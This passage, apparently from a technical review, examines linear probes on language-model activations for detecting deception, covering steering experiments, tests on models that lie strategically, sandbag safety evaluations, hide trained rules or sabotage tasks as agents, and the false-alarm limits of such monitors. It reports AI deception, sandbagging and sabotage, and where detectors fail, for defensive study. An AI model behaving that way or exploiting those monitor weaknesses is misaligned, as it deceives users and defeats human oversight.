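Generated text was less stable. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size altered the first generated token for 2.1% of inputs. By the twentieth token, the two runs differed for 25% of inputs. Accuracy on generated tokens moved by up to 2.35 points, and 2.8% of verdicts changed. Nearly all of these changes came from the differences in text. Where the two runs generated the same tokens, at most 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where the tokens differed.

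Average accuracy understates how many verdicts change, because verdicts that switch from right to wrong cancel those that switch from wrong to right. Khatri found that it understated the number by a factor of two to nine. A team that uses a probe to flag individual conversations should therefore compare verdicts case by case, and expect some to change if it regenerates the model's answer.

For a fixed text, a least-squares probe should be about as stable as a logistic one. Khatri found that rounding noise tends to be largest in the directions where activations vary most, with a rank correlation of 0.88. If the noise covariance were exactly $\epsilon^2C$, where $C$ is the covariance of the activations, the noise in the score would have variance $\epsilon^2\,w^\top Cw$, which is $\epsilon^2$ times the variance of the score itself, for any weight vector $w$. Large weights on low-variance directions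 would then not increase the noise relative to the score's variance.

Number formats can also cause a probe to fail. In Gemma-3-4B, some activations exceeded 65,504, the largest value float16 can hold, and the stored activations from the middle layers onwards contained no usable numbers. A single invalid entry is enough to make $X^\top X$ unusable, so researchers need to check for invalid values before fitting a least-squares probe.

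## Experiments that change activations along the probe direction

A least-squares probe's weights are computed only from activations and labels, so they do not depend on how the network's later layers use those activations. Two networks with identical activations at one layer would get the same probe, even if their later layers processed the activations differently.

Suppose two coordinates both average +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with independent noise of variance 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second, and the later layers use only the first. Least squares weights each coordinate in inverse proportion to its noise variance, so the second gets 100 times the weight of the first. The probe predicts the label almost without error, but it relies mainly on the second coordinate, which has no effect on the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026)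 points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and that an intervention is needed to find out which of them, if any, the network uses.

### Large weights on channels without a signal

Researchers who decode brain recordings met a related problem earlier. A linear decoder takes a weighted sum of recording channels, such as electrodes on a person's scalp, to estimate, for example, which hand the person imagines moving. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows that a decoder can need large weights on channels that contain none of the signal being decoded.

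Their simplest example has two channels. The first records the signal of interest $s$ plus a disturbance $d$, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance:

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers $s$ exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The weights are equal in size even though only one channel contains $s$, so the size of a weight does not measure how much signal its channel contains. In a second example, with two Gaussian classes, the best weights are (1, 2). The second channel has the same average in both classes but gets twice the weight of the first, and including it raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92.

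To find where a signal appears, Haufe and colleagues multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the channels. They call the result an activation pattern. If $s$ and $d$ are independent with variances 1 and $v$, the pattern in the first example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1+v&v\\v&v\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

which correctly places the whole signal in the first channel. For an unpenalised least-squares probe, the pattern has the same direction as the reverse regression, so with two classes it is the difference in means.

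In a simulation with 64 channels, Haufe and colleagues compared the weights of logistic decoders with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data raised the correlation to at least 0.96 for every decoder. They warn that a penalty alone does not make weights interpretable, because its effect on the pattern depends on that covariance.

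*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) found the same division in image classifiers. The researchers inserted artificial concepts, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin, and measured how the activations changed. The weights of a maximum-margin probe separated images with and without the concept better than the difference in means did, but the difference in means was closer to the measured change at every layer tested.

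A pattern still doesn't show whether the network uses the signal. In the example with two noisy coordinates, the pattern is (1, 1), but the later layers use only the first coordinate.

### Swapping one component between two inputs

A researcher can change an activation inside a neural network and let the computation continue. Emneby and colleagues test a direction by running the network on a "base" input and replacing the activation's component along that direction with the component from a "source" input. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the change is

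$$\Delta a=\left(v^\top a_{\text{source}}-v^\top a_{\text{base}}\right)v$$

The part of the activation perpendicular to $v$ stays the same. If the network uses $v$ to represent the concept, the output should move from the right answer for the base towards the right answer for the source.

In the two-coordinate example, when the base is a false statement and the source is a true one, a swap along the probe's direction changes the first coordinate by about 0.02 on average, although the classes differ by 2 in that coordinate. A swap along (1, 1) changes it by the full 2. The probe's direction separates the classes far better than (1, 1) does, but only the swap along (1, 1) would change the output much.

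Emneby and colleagues compare the directions found by the unpenalised least-squares probe, ridge probes, and distributed alignment search. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the direction along which swaps move the output closest to the correct answer for the source, regardless of how well that direction predicts the label. It therefore provides a reference for how close swaps along a single direction can bring the output to that answer.

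### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

The first experiment uses the birth years of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt is a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. The expected decade, between 0 and 9, is the average of the ten possible digits weighted by the model's probabilities. The probes read the 4,096-dimensional activation at the last token of the name in layer 8, the layer where interventions had the strongest effect in an earlier sweep.

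There was already good evidence that editing activations along some direction would change the model's answer. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) edited Llama 2's activations along directions that covary strongly with birth year. For the philosopher Karl Popper, the edits changed the model's answer from the correct 1902 to later years such as 1929 and 1957. If editing along a probe's direction has no effect here, the probe is probably at fault, since the model does have a usable direction.

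The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the expected decade after the swap and the source person's decade. The table gives results for Llama and for a small transformer, described below, whose loss is on a different scale. The prediction errors were measured on the data used to fit the probes.

| Network and direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Angle to trained direction |
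|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, unpenalised | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |
| Small transformer, unpenalised | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

Swaps along the unpenalised direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as leaving Llama's activations unchanged. Swaps along the ridge direction about halved the loss, almost as much as swaps along the direction trained on interventions, even though the ridge weights were fitted only to birth years. Control was still partial, since the typical gap, measured as the square root of the loss, fell from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with the trained direction.

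The unpenalised probe failed because it puts large weights on directions with little variance, as the formula for each principal direction predicts. Activations had a variance of 0.02 along the unpenalised direction and 3.8 along the ridge direction, so a typical swap moved the activation by about 0.2 along the first and 2.8 along the second. The experiment shows that natural variation along the unpenalised direction hardly affects the answer, but it does not rule out an effect from a much larger change.

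Components that have no effect separately might have one in combination. To check, Emneby and colleagues ran the intervention-trained search again, restricted to the 100 principal directions with the largest unpenalised weights. They found no combination that changed the output. Those 100 directions hold only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the check leaves most of the probe untested.

### A transformer with a known correct answer

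In the second experiment, researchers can calculate the correct output for any intervention. The data come from a hidden Markov process, which moves at random among three hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. The best prediction of the next token depends on the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. These three probabilities are called the belief.

In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer of width 64 on this process and showed that linear probes recover the belief almost perfectly. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to the same network's activations on every possible sequence of one to eight tokens, weighting each sequence by its probability, so the fit has no sampling noise.

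A belief has three coordinates, so the probe has three weight vectors, which span a plane. To move the network from one belief to another, the researchers made the smallest change to the activation that would shift the probe's output by the required amount. They then compared the network's next-token probabilities with the correct ones for the new belief, using 496 target beliefs and three starting points. For the direction-finding search, they used swaps to train two perpendicular directions instead of one. The table gives the angles between the resulting planes.

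The unpenalised probe's prediction error was about 42 times smaller than the ridge probe's, but steering with it had almost no effect. The ridge probe steered the network mostly as intended, with an intervention loss about 110 times smaller than the unpenalised probe's. A single principal direction accounted for 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight, and the activations had a variance of only $10^{-18}$ along it. The smallest change that shifts a probe's output by a given amount is mostly along the principal directions with the largest weights, so nearly all of the edit was along a direction that doesn't affect the network's output.

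A variance of $10^{-18}$ means a standard deviation of one billionth, which is below the rounding error of a 32-bit number close to 1. Some regression software would have discarded such a direction automatically. The result therefore demonstrates the problem clearly, but it is perhaps an extreme case.

On Llama, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out birth years worse than the ridge probe did, so testing on held-out data would have revealed that it was flawed. The same test would have missed the flaw on the small transformer, where the unpenalised probe's error on held-out token sequences was 0.00043, compared with 0.0049 for the ridge probe.

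### The successful penalty was chosen by its effect

Emneby and colleagues used a range of penalties to fit ridge probes to the labels, then kept the probe with the lowest intervention loss. The selected penalty was $\lambda=10{,}000$ for Llama and 0.1 for the small transformer.

Choosing the penalty by prediction error could have given a different value. As $\lambda$ increased, the error on the fitted data rose steadily, while the intervention loss fell and then rose again. The paper doesn't report how well a penalty chosen by cross-validation would have worked in the interventions. On the small transformer, choosing by held-out error would have selected the unpenalised probe instead of the ridge probe that worked.

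With a very large $\lambda$, the ridge direction matches the pattern of the unpenalised probe, the direction used in Haufe and colleagues' remedy. In these experiments, a moderate penalty gave a better direction for interventions than a very large one.

The evidence covers two continuous targets and one language model, and it includes no deception labels. Emneby and colleagues also note that their theory concerns regression on continuous targets, whereas most published probes are logistic.

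### Truthfulness and sentiment

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran a similar comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B with two-class labels, which recorded whether an answer was true or whether a review was positive. They computed the ridge direction as $(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$, using the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ in place of the scatter, so the results apply directly to least squares.

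They steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation instead of swapping in a value from another input. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect, so they set the strength for each direction to cause the same average change in the model's predictions on neutral sentences across all directions.

The probes that detected concepts best used a penalty close to the average within-class variance per dimension and had held-out AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference in means had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with penalties 10 to 316 times the average variance, which give directions much closer to the difference in means. The best penalty was larger for steering than for detection in all six combinations of model and concept, and in 59 of 60 combinations in a sweep over layers.

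How well the direction with the best AUROC steered the model depended on the concept. For truthfulness, it shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference in means, and an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better. That advantage disappeared in two of the three models when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering.

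### Interventions with deception labels

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared logistic and difference-in-means directions for deception on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They steered the activations of an honest transcript, then asked the model whether the assistant in it was being deceptive. On transcripts like those used for training, the strongest steering along the difference-in-means direction shifted the model's answer by 1.5 times the usual gap between its answers for honest and deceptive transcripts. Steering of the same relative size along the logistic direction shifted it by only 0.13 times that gap.

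Steering had much less effect on what the model wrote than on its answers about transcripts. In role-playing scenarios, steering along the difference in means moved the model's answer about the transcript by 0.35 times the gap. But when the model wrote its own replies, steering changed a second language model's ratings of their deceptiveness by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, and strong steering made the text less coherent. Each rating was an average over only 24 replies. A direction can therefore affect how a model classifies deception without much influence on whether it deceives.

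*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) reports a similarly weak effect on behaviour. In 27 scenarios where the model could disclose a hidden fact, steering along a deception probe's direction changed the disclosure rate by +2 percentage points with one sign and −9 with the other. Both 95% intervals included zero, but they also included changes of more than ten points.

A direction can also steer a model when it comes from a token where probes barely detect the concept. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct detected almost no spontaneous deception at the last token of the prompt, yet directions taken from that token steered the model best. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied image models trained to count objects. In the middle layers, the tokens covering the objects strongly influenced the answer,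 although probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately, but changing those tokens had no effect on the answer.

### Which test each use needs

A detector has to rank deceptive answers above honest ones, so the relevant test is how well it ranks held-out answers like those it will monitor. Intervention experiments can't replace this test, because the direction that best changes a model's answers may not be the one that best predicts the concept. In Llama, the best direction for changing answers explained only 31% of the variance in birth year, while the ridge direction explained 75%. A probe that has no effect in interventions can still be a good detector if the relationship it relies on also holds in new texts.

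Showing that a model uses a direction to produce its answers requires an intervention. In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe predicted held-out beliefs very well, but changing activations along its direction failed to change the output. A claim that a direction can steer a model also requires an intervention, and the researcher has to measure the behaviour they want to change. Detecting deception and reducing it may require two different directions from the same training data.

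## Tests on deceptive model outputs

### Strategic deception in Llama-3.3-70B

Deception probes are usually trained on simple, artificial lies but are meant to detect lies that a model tells in pursuit of a goal. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested this transfer on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. One of their training sets contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to simple role-playing scenarios. The test data came from more realistic settings, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, describe the 2025 probe as logistic.

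The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on the test sets. With a threshold that flagged 1% of chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence.

The recall figure depends on how the researchers set the threshold. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code that calibrates the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate to 73.2% but did not affect AUROC. If the scores of deceptive responses are roughly Gaussian, raising the threshold by about one standard deviation could cause this drop.

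### Instructions and styles

The instruction-pair study by Natarajan and colleagues is an earlier version of *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. In the later version, the wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in how well logistic probes performed on Gemma 2 9B. Each probe was trained on about 200 factual statements, with standardised coordinates and a ridge penalty. The ten test sets contained the model's own responses to situations such as pressure to lie for an employer.

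The mean AUROC on these sets was 0.689 with the original instructions from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. On one set, where pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned, AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, it flagged a truthful answer from a model whose role called for loyalty to Boeing. It also flagged a lot of innocent fiction.

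Natarajan and colleagues then wrote instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each test set raised the mean AUROC to 0.797. They made this choice using the test data, which overstates the gain to expect in use. The sandbagging set, where models deliberately underperform, has 74 honest and 127 deceptive responses. If 16 equally good probes made independent errors on that set, the best would beat the average by about 0.07 by chance. The reported gain there was 0.14. The real probes were correlated, so chance probably explains less than half of the gain.

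Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained on part of each test set did much better, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain a direction that separates the classes in each set, but the probes trained on instruction pairs often miss it.

Changes in style can also make a probe fail. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained logistic probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, using factual questions that the models answered under honest or deceptive instructions. On similar held-out answers, the best probe for each model had an AUROC of at least 0.998. When the models also had to answer in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a robot, the average AUROC for the 27-billion-parameter model fell to 0.485.

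*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* attributes this collapse to narrow training data. Adding four of the styles to the training set raised AUROC on the other four from 0.921 to 0.983. But both figures come from layer 34, while the 0.485 comes from layer 27. At layer 34, the probe trained without the added styles already averaged about 0.92 across all eight. Most of the apparent recovery therefore came from switching layers, and the varied training data added about 0.06 on unseen styles.

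The same study concludes that deception does not lie along a single direction, partly because a probe restricted to the first principal direction reached an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But an ordinary linear probe also scores texts along a single direction, and it was nearly perfect on the same data. The restricted probe's lower score shows only that the direction of greatest variance is not the best one for detecting deception.

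The transfer results are better evidence against a universal direction. For the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on answers that contradict the model's own beliefs. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a linear probe, removed its direction from the activations and trained another. They found about 20 directions related to deception in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models.

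### Probes that rank lies below honest answers

*Beyond Liars' Bench* compared logistic and difference-in-means probes on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and deceptive chat replies. The test sets cover four situations:

- The model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, for example that it is human.
- The model denies knowing the user's gender after training to keep it secret.
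- The model picks a wrong answer to a question about dangerous biology or cybersecurity.
- The model denies having dangerous knowledge that it has.

The table gives AUROC at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the model. The last column gives results for logistic probes trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. These probes use the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether it had been deceptive.

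| Test set | Logistic | Difference in means | Logistic, trained on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Secret about gender | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Denial of dangerous knowledge | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

Reversing the sign of a probe with an AUROC of 0.14 would raise its AUROC to 0.86. But a researcher would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know that the sign is wrong, and the reversed probe would then fail on the other sets. Probes fitted with either rule scored the denials in reverse, which suggests that the training data caused the problem.

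Two probes with similar AUROCs also had very different recall on the wrong answers to dangerous questions. At the earlier layer, the logistic and difference-in-means probes had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.62, but at the study's default threshold, the logistic probe caught 96% of the deceptive answers and the difference-in-means probe caught none.

Other researchers saw the same reversals in July 2026, when 19 teams competed to detect lies by Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron models. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that led for most of the month, trained more than ten linear probes, mostly by difference in means. After the competition, it tested the five it still had on a wide collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets but reversed significantly on at least one.

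EleutherAI's final entry relied mainly on a second language model that read the transcript. The entry used one difference-in-means probe, and only when the transcript contained tool calls but no factual claim that the second model could check. The full entry had a mean AUROC of 0.945 on the validation data, compared with 0.926 for the group's entry without access to the model's internals.

The threshold also affected the organisers' own baseline probes. On one dataset with Qwen, a probe described as a "mean probe" had an AUROC of 0.950 but a balanced accuracy of only 0.635. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest responses it clears, so guessing gives 0.5.

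### Lies instilled by training

Cooney and colleagues wanted to know whether probes that detect prompted lies also detect lies that a model learned through training. They fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to follow hidden rules and deny them when asked, which produced 13 trained models. One assumed that every user was female, for example, and another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. The researchers kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth.

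The researchers trained two probes. One followed the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and the other learned from activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to the question "did you lie in the last message?". For each probe, they tried difference in means, logistic regression and a small neural network, and used whichever worked best on validation data, so the main results do not compare these three approaches.

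| Median over models | Goldowsky-Dill method | Follow-up question |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy, trained lies | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| AUROC, prompted lies | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| AUROC, trained lies | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On trained lies, the Goldowsky-Dill method's decisions were close to guessing, but it still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four (an AUROC of 0.75). The researchers had set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. A threshold chosen for the new data would have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the scores of lies and honest answers would still have overlapped heavily.

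Cooney and colleagues also gave ordinary models the gender rule in a system prompt, without any training. The Goldowsky-Dill probe was again near chance, while the follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The Goldowsky-Dill probe thus failed on this type of secret even without fine-tuning, whereas fine-tuning seems to be why the follow-up probe lost its signal.

### Sabotage by agents

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports the largest test of deception probes so far. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the speaker has reason to believe is false, and trained four types of probe on nine models. The simplest type averages the outputs of logistic probes on six layers. The most complex is a small transformer that reads all six layers and every token of the last exchange.

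In the sabotage tests, the researchers gave an agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, also told it to carry out a hidden one. After each action, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in the answer, once with "Yes" and once with "No". The difference between the probe's scores for the two answers measured how suspicious the action was.

The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on 14 sabotage scenarios, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On most of the larger models, the averaged logistic probes were within 0.05 of the more elaborate ones. On Kimi K3, the largest model tested, the averaged probes reached 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the two probes that read many tokens.

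At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters had 25 to 28 percentage points higher recall on sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The researchers set each detector's threshold on the test data, which makes the comparison fair but the recall optimistic, because a deployed monitor's threshold has to be set in advance.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested seven of the trained-liar types from Cooney and colleagues, plus one of their own. The transformer probe had an AUROC above 0.90 on five of the eight, between 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the model that does badly at maths. These results are better than those of Cooney and colleagues, but the training data, the type of probe and the selection of test answers all differed. The probe did about as well as asking the model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing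 the probabilities of the two possible answers. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for asking the model.

### What these results say about least squares

None of the 2026 studies includes a least-squares, ridge or LDA probe in its main comparison. The closest is Truth2D, a probe based on the truth-and-polarity method described earlier. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, it did about as well as the logistic probe.

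The results for the averaged logistic probes in *Telling FIBS* are the most likely to carry over to least squares. With 152,980 training transcripts and 2,048 to 8,192 dimensions, there are at least 18 examples per dimension, so the fit is far from the double-descent peak. With this much data, logistic and least-squares directions should also be similar if the activations roughly meet Li and Duan's conditions and contain no extreme outliers.

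These probes also worked without closely fitting their training labels. Across all the single-layer linear and neural-network probes in the study, the highest average logistic loss in any layer was 0.51, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess. A probe can have a loss this high without misclassifying anything if all its scores are small, so this doesn't prove that the classes overlapped. But such a loss would be unusual for a probe that had memorised its training set.

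The failures of logistic probes are more likely than their successes to recur with least-squares probes. If the training data contain nothing to distinguish deception from an instruction to deceive, a probe cannot learn the difference with either squared or logistic loss.

### What the labels record

Many datasets label an answer "deceptive" if the model was instructed to deceive. In the Gemma 3 study, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have been correct, because the model answered truthfully despite the instruction. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe performed almost equally well whether the deceptive examples were verified lies (AUROC 1.000) or answers in which the model had failed to lie (0.998). The probe had learned to recognise the instruction, or an intention that follows from it, rather than the lie.

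Such a probe might help detect an intention to deceive, but it is less clear that it would detect a model that decides to lie without being instructed to. A test on deliberate underperformance was planned for the Gemma 3 study but dropped because the models rarely complied.

EleutherAI's final probe separated lying from the instruction to lie. Its direction was based on the difference in activations between cases where a model told to lie did so and cases where it stayed honest under the same instruction. Both classes contain the instruction, so its effect on the activations largely cancels out.

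Honest words within a deceptive response cause a related problem. A false answer may contain a greeting, some correct background and one false claim, but researchers often give all its tokens the same label. *Beyond Liars' Bench*, for example, trains on individual response tokens. Let $q$ be the share of tokens in deceptive responses that express the lie, $\mu_L$ their average activation, $\mu_D$ the average of the other tokens in those responses, and $\mu_H$ the average in honest responses. The difference in means is then

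$$q\,(\mu_L-\mu_H)+(1-q)\,(\mu_D-\mu_H)$$

The first term comes from the lie and the second from its surroundings, such as the topic, the style or the effect of the instruction. If one token in ten expresses the lie, a difference in surroundings contributes as much to the probe as a difference nine times larger due to the lie. In the instruction-pair method, $q$ is zero because researchers cut off each statement before it becomes true or false, so the entire direction comes from the instruction's effect on the words before the cutoff.

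Averaging scores over a whole response causes the opposite problem. If a lie takes up 15 tokens of a 300-token reply, it raises the average by only a twentieth of its effect on those tokens.

A false statement is also not a lie if the model believes it. Benchmarks often determine what a model believes by asking it the same question several times without any pressure to lie. But a role-playing prompt might lead the model to adopt a false belief for the length of the conversation, and fine-tuning might replace a belief or train the model to respond automatically. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. In one of these families, a model trained to treat users as female still assumed they were male in 23% of test cases.

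Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with users on free accounts. Their probe ranked the model's denials to business customers as lies almost perfectly, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. Either the probe missed those lies or the model did not believe, in that context, that it had the goal of promoting the provider. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, but the model's external behaviour alone cannot show which is correct.

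Definitions of lying also differ. EleutherAI describes a reply that correctly places Ankara in Turkey, announces a deceptive answer for the sake of the exercise, and then places Ankara in Luxembourg. Liars' Bench counts this as a lie because the model states something it believes to be false. Under the ordinary definition it isn't a lie, since nobody is meant to believe the statement.

A probe could also score well on some correctly labelled data without detecting dishonesty. EleutherAI paired 120 trivia questions with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was false for the 60 questions that Gemma 3 27B reliably answered correctly and true for the 60 that it reliably got wrong. Whether a different model could answer the question predicted the label with an AUROC of about 0.82, so a probe could reach a similar score by recognising easy questions.

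### Why more data does not remove these errors

These errors come from the instruction, the surrounding text or the topic, and the activations contain information about all three. The noise therefore depends on the example, so the earlier result for uniform noise does not apply.

A small model of the Gemma 3 data shows the effect. Let $p$ be +1 if the instruction is deceptive and −1 if it is honest, in equal numbers. Let $t$ be +1 if the model lies and −1 if it doesn't. The model never lies under honest instructions, and lies in 65% of cases under deceptive ones. The activation has two coordinates:

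$$a=(p+\varepsilon_1,\;t+\varepsilon_2)$$

where both noise terms are independent and Gaussian with variance 0.25. With unlimited data, least squares gives these results:

| Labels used for fitting | Weights | AUROC for lies, deceptive instructions only |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model lied ($t$) | (0.16, 0.68) | 0.997 |
| Which instruction it received ($p$) | (0.71, 0.16) | 0.74 |
| Whether it lied, with 17.5% random errors | (0.11, 0.44) | 0.997 |

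The last two rows have the same share of wrong labels, but random errors only shorten the weight vector, while errors that follow the instruction turn it towards the wrong coordinate. A larger sample would make the estimate of that wrong direction more precise.

A researcher would not find the problem by testing on held-out data labelled in the same way. The second probe has an AUROC of 0.999 against labels based on the instruction, so it would look slightly better than a probe that actually detects lies.

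Low estimates of label noise do not rule this out either. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, using a language model's judgment as the reference. The estimate misses any errors the language model shares with the labels, and it cannot show whether the remaining errors cluster in one kind of transcript. Researchers can get better evidence by checking labels within groups that share an instruction, topic and style.

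### One deceptive response in a thousand

Even a probe trained on perfect labels produces mostly false alarms when deception is rare. Suppose a probe has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and one response in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 responses, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest responses, which is 999. The precision, or share of flagged responses that are deceptive, is

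$$\frac{95}{95+999}=8.7\%$$

With the corrected recall of 73.2% from Cooney and colleagues, precision would be 6.8%. The false positive rate matters more than recall here. For half the flags to be correct at 95% recall, the probe could wrongly flag at most about one in 1,050 honest responses.

A precision of 8.7% is a large improvement for a person who reviews flagged responses. The reviewer would find 95 deceptive responses among the 1,094 flagged, or about one in 12, compared with one in 1,000 when reading responses at random. If the system instead blocked every flagged response, it would block more than ten honest responses for each deceptive one.

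A probe can still be useful for review even if its scores for deceptive and non-deceptive responses overlap much more. The table assumes that scores in both classes are Gaussian with equal spread, and that one response in 1,000 is deceptive.

| AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Precision at that threshold | Recall if half the flags must be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 37% | 3.6% | 1% |
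| 0.96 | 56% | 5.3% | 11% |
| 0.9975 | 95% | 8.7% | 79% |

The first row corresponds to the earlier Gaussian case, in which even the best possible probe misclassifies 16% of balanced data. At a 1% false positive rate, a response the probe flags is 36 times as likely to be deceptive as a response drawn from all traffic. That can be enough to choose which responses a person should read first. But if half the flagged responses must be deceptive, the probe detects almost none of the deceptive responses.

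The last column is hard to verify. At an AUROC of 0.9975, it requires a false positive rate of about 0.08%, so a test with 1,000 honest responses would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. A researcher would need roughly 125,000 honest responses to observe 100 false alarms. The Gaussian assumption is also least reliable in the extreme tail, where this threshold lies.

The false positive rate may be higher in use than in testing. Suppose 5% of honest traffic is fiction, and a probe flags 30% of the fiction but only 1% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is then 2.45%, and precision at 95% recall falls to 3.7%. For an agent, false alarms also accumulate over steps. If they are independent and occur in 1% of steps, 39% of honest 50-step runs will trigger at least one.

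A second check can raise precision. If a slower monitor also flags 90% of the deceptive responses that the probe flagged and 5% of the honest ones, about 86 deceptive and 50 honest responses remain, for a precision of 63%. This assumes that the monitor is no more likely to err on honest responses that the probe flagged than on other honest responses, but fiction and role-play could cause false positives in both.

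### Probes in deployed systems

The developers' probes that have been publicly described in some technical detail target misuse rather than deception. Google DeepMind's 2026 paper on probes for Gemini, discussed at the start, concerns requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In their survey of recent work and production systems, Hollinsworth and colleagues describe the Gemini work as extending probes that learn which tokens to attend to, and the Anthropic probe as combining several layers linearly and updating its score as text arrives.

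Least squares could produce a linear combination of layers if a researcher joined the layers' activations into one long vector before fitting. But the description omits the fitting rule, so it is not evidence that Anthropic uses least squares.

Deception is also harder to label than misuse. A reviewer can often recognise a request for help with a cyberattack from its text, but whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Good results from misuse probes are therefore weak evidence about how well a deception probe would work in deployment. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 account of monitoring its internal coding agents as an example of monitoring without access to activations. The system described there reads the agents' actions and written reasoning.
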